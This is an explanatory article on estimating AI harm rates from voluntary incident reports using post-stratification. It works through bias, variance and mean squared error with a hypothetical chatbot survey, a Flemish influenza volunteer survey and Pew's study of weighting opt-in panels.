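# Estimating AI harm rates from voluntary incident reports: post-stratification, bias and variance

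## Reports, rates and the cost of correcting a sample

An AI incident report records an occasion when an AI system did harm or nearly did, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm, a fraudster using a cloned voice, or a self-driving car hitting something. Most such reports are voluntary, and several public collections gather them, largely from the news. One of these, the AI Incident Database, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). Regulators, insurers and developers would like to use the reports to estimate a harm rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Those occasions, called the exposure, may be conversations, users or miles driven.

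Survey statisticians face a similar problem when people choose whether to respond. One standard remedy is post-stratification, which splits the finished sample into groups and weights each group by its known share of the population. This can remove one kind of error, but it usually makes the estimate less precise. No published study appears to apply post-stratification to AI incident reports, so any account of its likely effect there has to rely on survey theory and on fields where researchers have checked its results.

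### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports that a collection can expect to receive is a product:

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{reporting probability}$$

The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event is recorded in the data. Abraham and colleagues split incident counts into these three factors, as do Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

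Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations in a year, and one in a thousand is harmful. If one in a hundred harmful conversations leads to a report, there will be ten reports that year. If there are twenty the next year, the harm rate may have doubled. It could also have fallen by two thirds while use tripled and press interest doubled the probability of reporting (3 × 2 × ⅓ = 2). Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists four possible explanations for a doubled count (more failures, more reporting, better detection, more use) and points out that the count alone cannot distinguish them, although each would call for a different policy.

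Exposure is hard to measure. Santoro treats self-driving vehicles as the one AI domain where this problem largely does not arise, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In hiring, nearly every large American employer uses software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many decisions the software shapes. In medicine, even the unit of exposure is debatable. One could divide harms by the number of model outputs, the number of decisions in which a clinician responded to a recommendation, or the number of patient visits during which an AI system was running, and each would give a different rate.

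Dividing the number of reports by exposure still leaves the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability. If that probability stayed constant, it would cancel when one compared two years, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends in harm and exposure more than absolute levels. But it may well change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, says that public attention to AI increases reports to the AI Incident Database, while each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine, which reduces them.

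Records also differ in how much they cover. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), counts a whole malware campaign as one record, however many victims it had. Its compilers state that none of their counts estimates how common failures are.

### Samples, bias and variance

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. An example is a random audit of a chatbot, in which reviewers check a random sample of all conversations for harm, whether or not anyone complained. Voluntary reports are a convenience sample, also called a non-probability sample, which consists of cases that were easy to get and whose chances of inclusion are unknown.

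Mathematical theory justifies generalizing from a probability sample to the population. With a convenience sample, generalizing depends on untested assumptions about how the people in the sample differ from everyone else, according to Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2020) in *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence*. In practice the distinction is less clear, and Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, a brief for a United States government agency, disagree about how much of it still holds. Brick defends the distinction. Bailey points to political polls that contact people at random and hear back from 1% or 2% of them, and argues that no survey today yields a truly random sample. Ordinary surveys therefore need correcting too, and most of the theory of reweighting was developed for them.

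Two quantities describe how far an estimate is likely to miss. Imagine collecting the sample again and again in the same way. The bias is the gap between the average of all those estimates and the truth. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. A larger sample shrinks the variance and leaves the bias where it was, so a huge convenience sample can give a very precise wrong answer. The mean squared error (MSE) adds the two together:

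$$\text{MSE} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

The square root of the mean squared error (MSE), the RMSE, is in the same units as the estimate and measures the typical size of its error. Lohr (2007), in *Comment*, gives a smaller MSE as the rationale for any kind of weighting adjustment. This standard is useful because a correction that removes bias can still leave the estimate further from the truth.

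### The two estimates

Let $p_h$ be group $h$'s share of the sample, $P_h$ its share of the population, and $\bar y_h$ the harm rate observed among its sampled members. The unweighted (raw) estimate and the post-stratified estimate are

$$\hat y_{\text{raw}} = \sum_h p_h\,\bar y_h \qquad\qquad \hat y_{\text{post}} = \sum_h P_h\,\bar y_h$$

The only change is from $p_h$ to $P_h$, which gives each member of group $h$ the weight $P_h/p_h$. In Lohr's example, a region has 100,000 urban and 30,000 rural residents, and a survey gets 1,100 urban and 200 rural respondents. Each rural answer then gets a weight of 1.5 and each urban answer about 0.91.

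Post-stratification needs harmless cases as well as harmful ones, since otherwise the harm rate in every stratum, $\bar y_h$, equals 100%. Case-only data, which record only harmful events, need a different correction, based on reporting probabilities.

In a hypothetical case, a company asks users whether its chatbot's last answer to them was harmful and records every reply, yes or no, so the harmless answers are counted too. Half of the users are at work and half at home, but 80% of the replies come from people at work. The true harm rate is 2% at work and 6% at home, so it is 4% across all users. For now, we assume that the people who reply are typical of their group. The raw estimate then centres on 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%, while the post-stratified estimate centres on 4%.

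Reweighting changed the estimate here because the groups differed in both their response rates and their rates of harm. Nguyen and Zhang's *An appraisal of common reweighting methods for nonresponse in household surveys* gives the general formula, which goes back to Thomsen in the 1970s. The change in the estimate equals the covariance, across groups, between the response rate and the observed outcome, divided by the overall response rate. If the response rate or the observed outcome is the same in every group, the covariance is zero and post-stratification doesn't change the estimate on average.

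### Two sources of bias

The people who reply are seldom typical of their group. Write $m_h$ for the expected harm rate among the sampled members of group $h$ and $\mu_h$ for the true rate in the whole group. The raw estimate centres on $\sum p_h m_h$ and the truth is $\sum P_h \mu_h$. Adding and subtracting $\sum P_h m_h$ splits the difference in two:

$$\text{bias of } \hat y_{\text{raw}} = \underbrace{\sum_h (p_h - P_h)\,m_h}_{C:\ \text{composition}} + \underbrace{\sum_h P_h\,(m_h - \mu_h)}_{W:\ \text{within-group selection}}$$

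Composition bias, $C$, arises because groups appear in the sample in the wrong proportions. Within-group selection bias, $W$, arises because the members of a group who enter the sample differ from those who do not. Post-stratification removes $C$ by setting $p_h$ to $P_h$, but it does not change $W$.

Composition bias and within-group selection bias can have opposite signs. In the chatbot example, suppose people who received a harmful answer are slightly more likely to reply, so that the rates in the sample are 3% at work and 7% at home. The composition bias is still 0.3 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = −1.2 percentage points, because people at home, who encounter more harm, are still underrepresented. The within-group selection bias is +1.0 points. The raw estimate therefore centres on 3.8%, only 0.2 points below the true rate of 4%. The post-stratified estimate centres on 5%, so correcting the sample makes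 the bias five times as large.

Removing $C$ increases the total bias whenever the two biases have opposite signs and $W$ is more than half the size of $C$. *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) warns that the same can happen in surveys with missing respondents. *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017), a set of slides by a Pew Research Center researcher, reports a comparison of 17 online samples from 2013 in which the error was larger after weighting in 12 of them. The slides do not attribute these increases to opposing biases, and other faults in the weights could have caused them.

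### What has to be true

Post-stratification can remove all the bias only if the analyst knows the population shares $P_h$. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, insists on the strict sense of the term, in which weighted totals must match known totals in every group, and the groups must not overlap and must together cover the population. Survey firms can often take these totals from a census. For AI, the relevant shares are shares of exposure. If the rate is per conversation, knowing that half of users are at home does not help much when those users have most of the conversations. An analyst who lacks the denominator of a harm rate will usually also lack its breakdown by group, and Mengesha and colleagues note that for most types of AI harm the usage data either do not exist or are not public.

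Weighting requires every group to appear in the sample, because no weight can raise an empty group to its proper share. Brick gives the example of the 5% of American adults who never go online and so cannot join an internet panel. A company's internal AI tool would likewise be missing from a public incident database if its failures were never reported outside the company.

Within each group, entry into the sample must be unrelated to harm, so that $m_h = \mu_h$. Under that condition, *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample (2018)* shows that the post-stratified estimate is unbiased in large samples. Mercer calls this condition exchangeability, meaning that the analyst has measured every characteristic that affects both inclusion and the outcome. It is the least plausible assumption for incident reports, since people commonly report because of harm. Finer groups (age by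 country by type of use) may make the assumption closer to true, but they leave fewer people in each group, and Kolenikov advises at least 50 respondents per group.

The sample must also record harm correctly. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for reducing selection bias are reliable only if the answers are accurate. False reports distort the estimate most when the true rate is low. If the true harm rate is 4%, a sample that mislabels 2% of harmless answers as harmful will show almost 6%, and group weights cannot correct that error. False answers can plausibly be that common. Brick cites a follow-up study of one opt-in panel in which more than 5% of respondents claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

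### When the correction pays

Even when every assumption holds, post-stratification has a cost. It leans on the groups with the fewest respondents, and their observed rates are the noisiest. Writing $V$ for variance, the two errors to compare are

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{raw}} = (C+W)^2 + V_{\text{raw}} \qquad\qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{post}} = W^2 + V_{\text{post}}$$

Correction pays when the fall in squared bias exceeds the rise in variance:

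$$C^2 + 2CW > V_{\text{post}} - V_{\text{raw}}$$

The left side is the bias term in Little and Vartivarian's comparison of weighted and unweighted means. If within-group selection bias is zero, this term reduces to $C^2$. In the version of the chatbot survey where harmed people reply more readily, it equals 1.44 − 2.40 = −0.96 squared percentage points. Correction also raises the variance, so it increases the mean squared error at every sample size.

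Now go back to the version where $W$ is zero. A yes-or-no outcome with rate $\mu_h$ has variance $\mu_h(1-\mu_h)$, which is 0.0196 at work and 0.0564 at home. With $n$ replies and the 80/20 split held fixed,

$$V_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h p_h\,\mu_h(1-\mu_h) = \frac{0.0270}{n} \qquad\quad V_{\text{post}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h \frac{P_h^2}{p_h}\,\mu_h(1-\mu_h) = \frac{0.0766}{n}$$

The variance rises by 0.0497/$n$, while the squared bias falls by 0.012² = 0.000144 whatever the sample size. The two changes are equal when $n$ is about 345.

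| Replies | RMSE, raw estimate (points) | RMSE, post-stratified estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 345 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

With 100 replies, only 20 come from home users, and on average about one of those 20 reports harm. Multiplying so few reports by 2.5 adds more error through variance than it removes in bias. With 10,000 replies, the raw estimate has almost no variance but is still biased by 1.2 points. Kolenikov's floor of 50 per group would allow post-stratification from 250 replies onward, somewhat before it starts to reduce total error in this case.

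### Kish's approximation

Survey researchers often estimate how much weighting increases variance with a shortcut from the statistician Leslie Kish. It multiplies the variance by one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The weights in the chatbot survey are 0.625 for people at work and 2.5 for people at home. Their mean over the sample is 1 and the mean of their squares is 1.56, so Kish's factor is 1.56. The true factor is 0.0766/0.0270, or about 2.8.

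Kish's factor fails here because it assumes that every observation is equally variable. At rates this low, variance rises with the harm rate, and the weights enlarge the group with the higher rate, home users. They supply a fifth of the replies but account for 92% of the variance of the post-stratified estimate. An analyst who used Kish's factor would put the break-even point at about 105 replies instead of 345, and would correct many samples that were better left uncorrected.

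Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, notes that Kish's formula depends on the weights being uncorrelated with the outcome, in which case the unweighted estimate would do as well or better. He also measures the loss of precision against a different baseline, a simple random sample of the same size. Against that baseline, the variance in the chatbot survey is about 2.0 times as large, so 345 reweighted replies give about as much precision as 173 random ones. A later article in the same journal, *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, calls Kish's measure informative only under special circumstances.

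Kish's shortcut can also overstate the variance. If the harm rates are swapped, so that people at work experience harm 6% of the time and people at home 2%, Kish's factor is still 1.56 because the weights are the same, but the true factor is now 0.86. In this case post-stratification reduces both variance and bias, so it improves the estimate at any sample size.

Little and Vartivarian reach a related conclusion by assuming equal variance within every group and asking how strongly the groups predict the outcome. Groups that predict who responds but not the outcome add variance and remove no bias. Groups that predict the outcome tend to lower the variance, and if they also predict response they lower the bias too. An analyst choosing how to divide up AI users should therefore look first for characteristics that predict harm, because those that predict only whether a user files a report can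 make the estimate worse.

### Choosing without knowing the truth

An analyst can compromise between full weights and none. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) treats weighting as a balance between matching the population's composition, to reduce bias, and keeping the sum of squared weights small, to reduce variance. Another compromise, multilevel regression and post-stratification, pulls the rates of small or noisy groups towards the overall sample rate before combining them. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) shows how the strength of the pull depends on group size and on the variation within and between groups. In the chatbot survey, a plain average of the raw and post-stratified estimates has an RMSE of 1.3 points at 345 replies, compared with 1.5 for either alone.

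The bigger obstacle is that analysts don't know all the quantities in the break-even rule. They can estimate composition bias as the difference between the raw and post-stratified results, but at 345 replies that difference averages 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.9, so a single survey could easily show no difference or one twice as large. Little and Vartivarian subtract an allowance for this noise before comparing the two errors, then pick the estimate with the smaller estimated MSE. Their procedure assumes that within-group selection bias, $W$, is zero. The sample holds no information about $W$ because the people who would reveal it did not reply. Measuring it requires a second source that does not depend on who volunteered, such as a random audit or a mandatory register.

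## A volunteer influenza survey: nine estimators compared

The Great Influenza Survey asks volunteers in the Netherlands and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to fill in an online questionnaire about their symptoms every week of the flu season. It began in 2003. Anyone can join at any time, so the volunteers are a convenience sample. Unlike a collection of incident reports, the survey also records the weeks when people were well, so researchers can calculate a rate and post-stratify it. In *Prevalence and Trend Estimation from Observational Data with Highly Variable Post-Stratification Weights*, Vandendijck, Faes and Hens (2016) did this for the winter of 2010–11 and compared the result with eight other estimates from the same answers. They also tested all nine methods on simulated populations with known true rates.

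### What post-stratification did to the estimate

In that season 4,551 people in Flanders supplied about 83,500 weekly records over 27 weeks. The outcome was influenza-like illness, a set of symptoms used as a proxy for flu when nobody tests for the virus. *Eight Years of the Great Influenza Survey to Monitor Influenza-Like Illness* (Vandendijck, Faes and Hens, 2013) defines it as a sudden fever of at least 38°C with headache or muscle pain, and with a cough or sore throat. By that definition, 5.12% of participants, or about 230 people, fell ill. *Estimating trends of influenza-like illness based on an observational study* (Vandendijck, 2011), a thesis that used nearly the same participants, reports 4.08% under a slightly different definition, which required muscle pain but accepted a runny nose.

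The 2016 analysis divided participants into 18 five-year age groups and weighted each group to its share of the Flemish population. Most participants were between 30 and 69, and only 32 were under ten, so the weights ranged from 0.46 to 35.70. In the group with the largest weight, each person who fell ill added 35.70/4,551, or 0.78 percentage points, to the post-stratified estimate, compared with 0.02 points in the raw estimate. If that group made up 5% of Flanders, it had about six members in the survey.

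Post-stratification raised the estimate from 5.12% to 7.10%, because the youngest groups had both the highest rates of illness and large weights. The 95% interval widened more than threefold, from 4.5–5.8% to 5.3–9.5%. These intervals imply standard errors of about 0.33 and 1.05 points, so the variance rose roughly tenfold.

Correcting for age was probably still worthwhile, provided that age was the only thing wrong with the sample. The two estimates differ by 1.98 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. Allowing for that noise, the squared composition bias is about 3.0 squared points, while post-stratification adds about 1.0 to the variance. The typical error (RMSE) would be about 1.8 points for the raw estimate and 1.0 for the post-stratified one.

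### Trimming weights and merging groups

Most of the added variance comes from a few people with very large weights. The simplest remedy is trimming, in which the analyst lowers every weight above a chosen cutoff to that cutoff and scales up the remaining weights to keep the total the same. Vandendijck and colleagues used a cutoff of 3.

In the chatbot survey from the previous section, a cutoff of 2 lowers the weight for people at home from 2.5 to 2 and raises the weight for people at work from 0.625 to 0.75. Home users then count for 40% of the estimate instead of their true 50%. The trimmed estimate centres on 3.6%, between the raw 2.8% and the true 4%. At 345 replies, it has an RMSE of 1.3 points, compared with 1.5 for both the raw and post-stratified estimates.

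The difficulty is choosing the cutoff. According to Vandendijck and colleagues, analysts mostly do this ad hoc, although systematic methods exist. In the flu data, a cutoff of 3 gave an estimate of 5.61%, only a quarter of the way from the raw estimate to the post-stratified one.

Merging small groups with their neighbours also limits the largest weights. *Monitoring influenza-like symptoms in the UK through participatory surveillance* (Green, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) uses a single age group for everyone under 45 of each sex, because FluSurvey, the British counterpart of the Flemish survey, had so few young participants. In 2024–25 only 32 of its 2,273 participants were under 18, or 1.4%, compared with 21% of the UK population. A separate group for children would have needed a weight of about 15, compared with about 4 for the merged group.

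Merging leaves some composition bias. Children make up a tenth of FluSurvey's under-45s but more than a third of the population's. If they fall ill at a different rate from young adults, the merged rate will be wrong. They probably do, since in the Flemish survey children up to 12 had roughly twice the risk of people aged 13 to 64.

### Shrinking the group rates

Trimming and merging ignore what the answers say about the groups. A random-effects model uses them, as multilevel regression and post-stratification does. It treats the 18 group rates as draws from a distribution, estimates from the data how widely they spread, and pulls each observed rate towards the centre of the distribution, moving the small groups furthest. If $\hat\mu_h$ is the adjusted rate in group $h$, and the sample is a small part of the population, the estimate is approximately

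$$\hat y_{\text{shrunk}} \approx \sum_h P_h\,\hat\mu_h$$

The population shares $P_h$ are the same as in post-stratification. Only the group rates differ.

Vandendijck and colleagues tried three centres for the distribution. The first was a common mean for all ages. With this centre, an estimated spread of zero gives every group the same rate and returns the raw estimate, while an unlimited spread leaves the observed rates unchanged and returns the post-stratified estimate. The second was a straight line, so the expected rate rises or falls steadily with age. The third and most flexible was a smooth curve fitted to the data. The model uses log-odds, which keeps every rate between 0 and 1.

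The flu estimate depended on what the age groups' rates were shrunk towards. Shrinking towards a common mean gave 5.96%, because it pulled the estimated rate for the few children towards the much lower rate of the middle-aged majority. Shrinking towards a line gave 6.88%, because a line can project a high rate for children from the trend among everyone else. The smooth curve was almost straight and also gave 6.88%. The intervals for the line and the curve were 30–40% narrower than the post-stratified interval.

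### Correcting the model with its own errors

Shrinking estimates towards a linear model adds bias if the true relationship between age and illness is not linear. The generalized regression estimator (GREG) guards against this by adding a weighted sum of the residuals, the differences between what participants reported and what the model predicted.

The weights on the residuals need care. With full post-stratification weights, the predictions cancel out and the result is the ordinary post-stratified estimate, with all its variance. Vandendijck and colleagues therefore trimmed the weights. Writing $w_h$ for the group's full weight and $c$ for the cutoff, a group with a weight above the cutoff contributes

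$$P_h\left[\frac{c}{w_h}\,\bar y_h + \left(1-\frac{c}{w_h}\right)\hat\mu_h\right]$$

With a cutoff of 3, the estimated rate for the group with a weight of 35.70 is based 8% on the observed rate among its few members and 92% on the model's prediction. Groups with weights below 3 stay close to their observed rates. In the flu data, the correction raised the common-mean estimate from 5.96% to 6.16% but lowered the line and curve estimates only from 6.88% to 6.82%. The larger change in the common-mean estimate suggests that the common-mean model was wrong for these data.

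### The simulation

Nobody knows the true rate of illness in Flanders that winter, so the flu data cannot show which estimate came closest. Vandendijck and colleagues therefore simulated populations of 6 million people in 18 groups and drew samples of 5,000. The weights ranged from about 0.4 to 25, and the smallest group had ten respondents. The six groups with weights above 3 contained 31% of the population but only 240 of the 5,000 respondents.

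They defined eight types of population by varying how the outcome depended on the group, then drew 25 populations of each type and took ten samples from each. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 10,000, for five of the eight types. Its last column shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value when the outcome followed a curve. For the three shrinkage models without a correction, these are the bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the model to simulated data.

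| Estimator | MSE, no differences | MSE, random differences | MSE, straight line | MSE, curve | MSE, levelling decline | Interval coverage, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratified | 1.70 | 2.85 | 1.16 | 1.88 | 1.82 | 93% |
| Raw | 0.46 | 1.83 | 0.43 | 16.09 | 4.16 | 0% |
| Trimmed at 3 | 0.68 | 1.92 | 0.86 | 5.61 | 2.41 | 24% |
| Shrunk to common mean | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 4.64 | 1.83 | 50% |
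| Common mean with GREG | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 3.14 | 1.73 | 59% |
| Shrunk to line | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 8.35 | 2.97 | 19% |
| Line with GREG | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 3.66 | 1.49 | 26% |
| Shrunk to smooth curve | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.74 | 94% |
| Smooth curve with GREG | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.66 | 1.52 | 1.49 | 93% |

When the groups do not differ, there is no composition bias to remove, and post-stratification almost quadruples the MSE. About half of the post-stratified estimator's variance then comes from the 30 respondents in the two smallest groups.

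In the curved case, the outcome falls from 68% in the youngest group to 36% in late middle age, then rises to 44% in the oldest. The sample has too many middle-aged people, so the raw estimate centres on about 41%, but the true value is about 45%. Its intervals are only 2.7 percentage points wide on average, and none of the 250 contains the true value.

In the straight-line column, the raw estimate has less than half the error of the post-stratified one, even though the outcome rises from 14% in the youngest group to 83% in the oldest and the sample's age mix is badly off. The sample is short of both young and old people by similar amounts, so the two shortfalls cancel. In the covariance formula from the previous section, this means that response and outcome both depend strongly on age, but their covariance across groups is close to zero. An analyst who knew only that the sample was unrepresentative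 and that age predicted the outcome would have corrected for age and made the estimate worse.

A wrong model can also do worse than a crude method: in the curved case, shrinking towards a line gave a higher MSE (8.35) than trimming did. The GREG correction cut that to 3.66, but raised the MSE from 0.30 to 0.50 when the line was right. Vandendijck and colleagues recommend the smooth curve with the correction because it did well everywhere. It beat ordinary post-stratification in every column, although it was seldom the best method for any one population. Its advantage disappeared with samples of 150, which were too small to estimate the curve well.

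Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, found a similar benefit in real data. He drew small samples from a Korean media survey and compared ten ways of estimating usage rates in 14 groups defined by age and sex, treating the full survey of more than 8,000 people as the truth. A model that shrinks group rates was as accurate with 100 respondents as direct estimates were with about 400. But its intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have, and this worsened with larger samples, which is a reason to be wary of the narrower intervals that shrinkage produces.

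### Why neither estimate always wins

Holt and Smith compared the raw and post-stratified estimates in a 1979 simulation. Neither had the lower error in every case, but post-stratification was usually much better, according to the summary in *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on a statistics blog. The Flemish simulation compares both with a multilevel model on the error of the population estimate, a comparison the post's author was still looking for.

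Holt and Smith's setting was kinder to post-stratification than a volunteer survey is. As Tian, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Stratified Permutational Berry–Esseen Bounds and Their Applications to Statistics*, describe it, the analyst starts from a simple random sample and forms the groups afterwards to gain precision. The group shares are then off only by chance, so the weights stay close to 1. Writing $\sigma_h^2$ for the variance of the outcome within group $h$, and $\mu$ for the overall rate, the two variances are approximately

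$$V_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h P_h\sigma_h^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_h P_h(\mu_h-\mu)^2$$

$$V_{\text{post}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_h P_h\sigma_h^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_h (1-P_h)\,\sigma_h^2$$

Post-stratification removes the variance that comes from differences between groups, but adds some because the number of people in each group isn't controlled. The added variance shrinks as $1/n^2$, so in a large sample even modest differences between groups make post-stratification worthwhile.

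Post-stratification gains very little when harms are rare. Suppose the chatbot company audits a random sample of conversations, half from work and half from home, with harm rates of 2% and 6%. Post-stratification starts to help at about 95 conversations, but it never cuts the variance by more than about 1%, however many conversations the company checks. Almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing which conversations within each group are harmful.

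### Following a rate from week to week

The flu survey's main purpose is to show when an epidemic rises and falls, but weekly estimates rest on far fewer cases. Vandendijck and colleagues found that the post-stratified weekly curve fluctuated too much to be useful in practice, so they extended the shrinkage model to also smooth the rate over time.

Smoothing over time can hide sudden changes. In a simulated epidemic with a sharp dip in the middle, the smoothing model smoothed the dip away, and its error rose steeply in those weeks. The GREG correction removed the bias. An AI system's harm rate could change just as abruptly when a developer replaces the model, and an analyst who smoothed monthly figures might miss the change.

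Weighting affected the height of the flu curve more than its shape. Vandendijck compared the survey with a network of general practitioners who report how many patients consult them with flu-like illness. With all participants included, the survey's weekly figures correlated with the network's at 0.78 before weighting and 0.77 after. But at the height of the season, weighting moved the survey's curve from below the network's to above it. Only about 62% of ill participants saw a doctor, so the true curve should be above the network's, which gives some support to the upward correction.

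### Volunteers who join because they are ill

All nine estimators assume that the volunteers in each age group are like a random sample of that group. Vandendijck and colleagues state this assumption, and the simulation builds it in. If it is false, all nine share the same kind of within-group selection bias, and their agreement is not evidence of how large that bias is.

There is good evidence that illness affected who joined the survey in its early years. In 2003–04, 67% of all illness episodes were reported in a participant's first questionnaire, which suggests that many people signed up because they were already ill. Vandendijck and colleagues found that the survey's rates in those years were two to three times as high as those from the doctors' network. By 2010–11 the share had fallen to 12%, and the gap between the two systems had closed. But 12% was still about twice the 5% or 6% one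 would expect if illness had nothing to do with joining, since participants that season filled in about 18 questionnaires each.

A survey that keeps asking the same people can deal with this bias by discarding everyone's first answers, as Green and colleagues do in FluSurvey before they apply any weights. This would not work for AI incident reports, because most people who report an incident do so only once, and discarding first reports would remove all their data.

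Volunteers may also be healthier or more careful than other people of their age. The analyst cannot tell this from their answers about illness, but can check a related characteristic whose true value is known, such as flu vaccination. In 2010–11, 74% of survey participants aged 65 and over were vaccinated, compared with 54% to 72% of that age group in three Belgian health surveys between 2001 and 2008. Vandendijck reports higher vaccination among participants in other age groups too. Such volunteers would make the survey underestimate flu, while ill people signing up would make it overestimate flu. Nobody has measured how far these two biases offset each other.

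Once analysts know about such a difference, it makes sense to add vaccination to the weights, but *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* points out that they can then no longer use it as a check. More weighting variables may not be enough. *Assessing dengue knowledge, attitudes and preventive practices in France and Italy*, a 2026 study of volunteers from the same European network of surveys, weighted its sample by age, sex and education but still warned that its participants were probably more health-conscious than the public. Opt-in survey panels give a better idea of how much bias remains after weighting, because researchers can compare the answers with official figures.

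### What would carry over to AI harms

For measuring AI harm, the flu survey's most useful feature is that it asks everyone the same question every week, whether or not they have been ill. A developer could do the same with a standing panel of users. This would provide a denominator for the harm rate, though the developer would still have to choose which panel members to count. Vandendijck divided weekly cases in turn by the number of people who answered that week, the number active that week and the number who had enrolled. The choice changed the height of the curve but hardly changed its shape.

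A panel would also avoid some of the distortion from relying on people to seek out an authority. The Belgian doctors' network recorded about six times as much flu-like illness as the Dutch one, yet the volunteer surveys in the two countries found similar rates. Vandendijck and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how often ill people see a doctor. In Flanders, 60–70% of ill participants did so, compared with 20–25% in the Netherlands.

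The simulation's result on post-stratification is harder to apply to AI harms, because the simulated outcomes affected roughly half the population. Suppose the curved case kept its sample of 5,000 and its pattern across groups, but every group's rate were divided by 446, making the overall rate one in a thousand. The squared bias would fall by a factor of 446², or about 200,000, while the variances would fall only by a factor of a few hundred. The raw estimate would then have an RMSE of about 0.04 percentage points and the post-stratified estimate about 0.09, nearly as large as the rate itself. Post-stratification would therefore double the error in the case where it had most clearly improved the estimate. With the same mix of respondents, it would take about 450,000 answers before post-stratification reduced the error.

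## Opt-in survey panels: how much bias adjustment removes

Online opt-in panels let researchers estimate how much bias remains after weighting, which was impossible with the Flanders volunteer survey because nobody knows how many people there really had flu in 2010–11. Survey companies build these panels from people who sign up to answer questionnaires, and researchers can ask them things that large government surveys also measure, such as whether they voted or have health insurance. The gap between the panel's weighted figure and the official one is only an estimate of the remaining bias, because the official surveys contain errors too.

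### Three panels and 24 benchmarks

Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) is a large test of this kind. In June and July 2016, the researchers gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in panels and collected more than 10,000 interviews from each. They drew random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people, weighted each in 14 ways, and compared the results with 24 benchmarks, mostly on civic life, technology, money and family. They repeated this procedure 1,000 times.

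The 14 sets of weights came from seven statistical procedures, each applied to two sets of variables. One set held only demographics: age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region. The other added party identification, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian. The seven procedures were three basic methods and four combinations of them:

- Raking adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on one variable, then on the next, and keeps cycling until it matches on all of them. Unlike post-stratification, it does not need the population share of every combination of characteristics.
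- Matching starts from a model sample of 1,500 people that represents the population, finds the most similar panel member for each, and discards everyone else.
- Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the panel and gives more weight to the unlikely ones.

Even the population targets required some modelling, because no government survey measures party identification or ideology. The researchers used other surveys to estimate the missing answers in a census survey. Anyone weighting AI users by type of use would probably have to estimate their targets in a similar way.

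The table gives the average bias over the 24 benchmarks, in percentage points and ignoring its direction.

| Adjustment | Average bias, 2,000 interviews | Average bias, 8,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Raking, demographics | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Raking, demographics and politics | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting, demographics and politics | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching, demographics and politics | 7.3 | 6.0 |

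Raking on demographics removed about a twelfth of the bias, and adding the political variables raised that share to a quarter. No procedure reduced the average bias below 6 percentage points. Quadrupling the sample did not reduce the bias left after raking, because the extra interviews came from the same kinds of people. Pew Research Center infers that panel members differ from the public in ways that none of the nine variables captures.

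The political variables reduced bias most for outcomes closely related to them. The panels overstated turnout in the 2014 election by 32 points. They also overrepresented registered voters by 19 points, so weighting on registration lowered the turnout estimate. The estimate was still 17 points too high, perhaps partly because some people falsely claimed to have voted.

Weighting made the estimates about personal finances less accurate. Panel members were poorer than the public (the share whose household had received food stamps was 13 points too high) but also better educated. Raking reduced the weight of graduates, which corrected the education mix but made the sample look even poorer. The composition bias from education had partly offset a within-group selection bias in the opposite direction, and raking removed only the composition bias.

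### When elaborate methods pay

Weighting added little variance to the panels' estimates compared with the bias it removed. At 2,000 interviews, raking on all nine variables widened the average margin of error from ±1.3 to ±1.9 points. If those averages described a single question, the variance of its estimate would rise by about 0.5 squared points and its squared bias would fall by about 31. At the prevalences typical of opinion surveys, weighting therefore easily satisfies the break-even rule, as long as the variables remove some bias.

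Averaged over all the benchmarks, the choice of method made almost no difference to total error. Raking had an RMSE of 6.5 points at 2,000 interviews and 6.3 at 8,000, while matching followed by propensity weighting and then raking had 6.4 and 6.2. Pew Research Center notes two exceptions. The three-stage method did better on political engagement, where the initial bias was largest, even though it discarded 6,500 interviews when the sample was 8,000. It did worse than raking on questions about family, because those estimates had little initial bias and discarding interviews brought no benefit.

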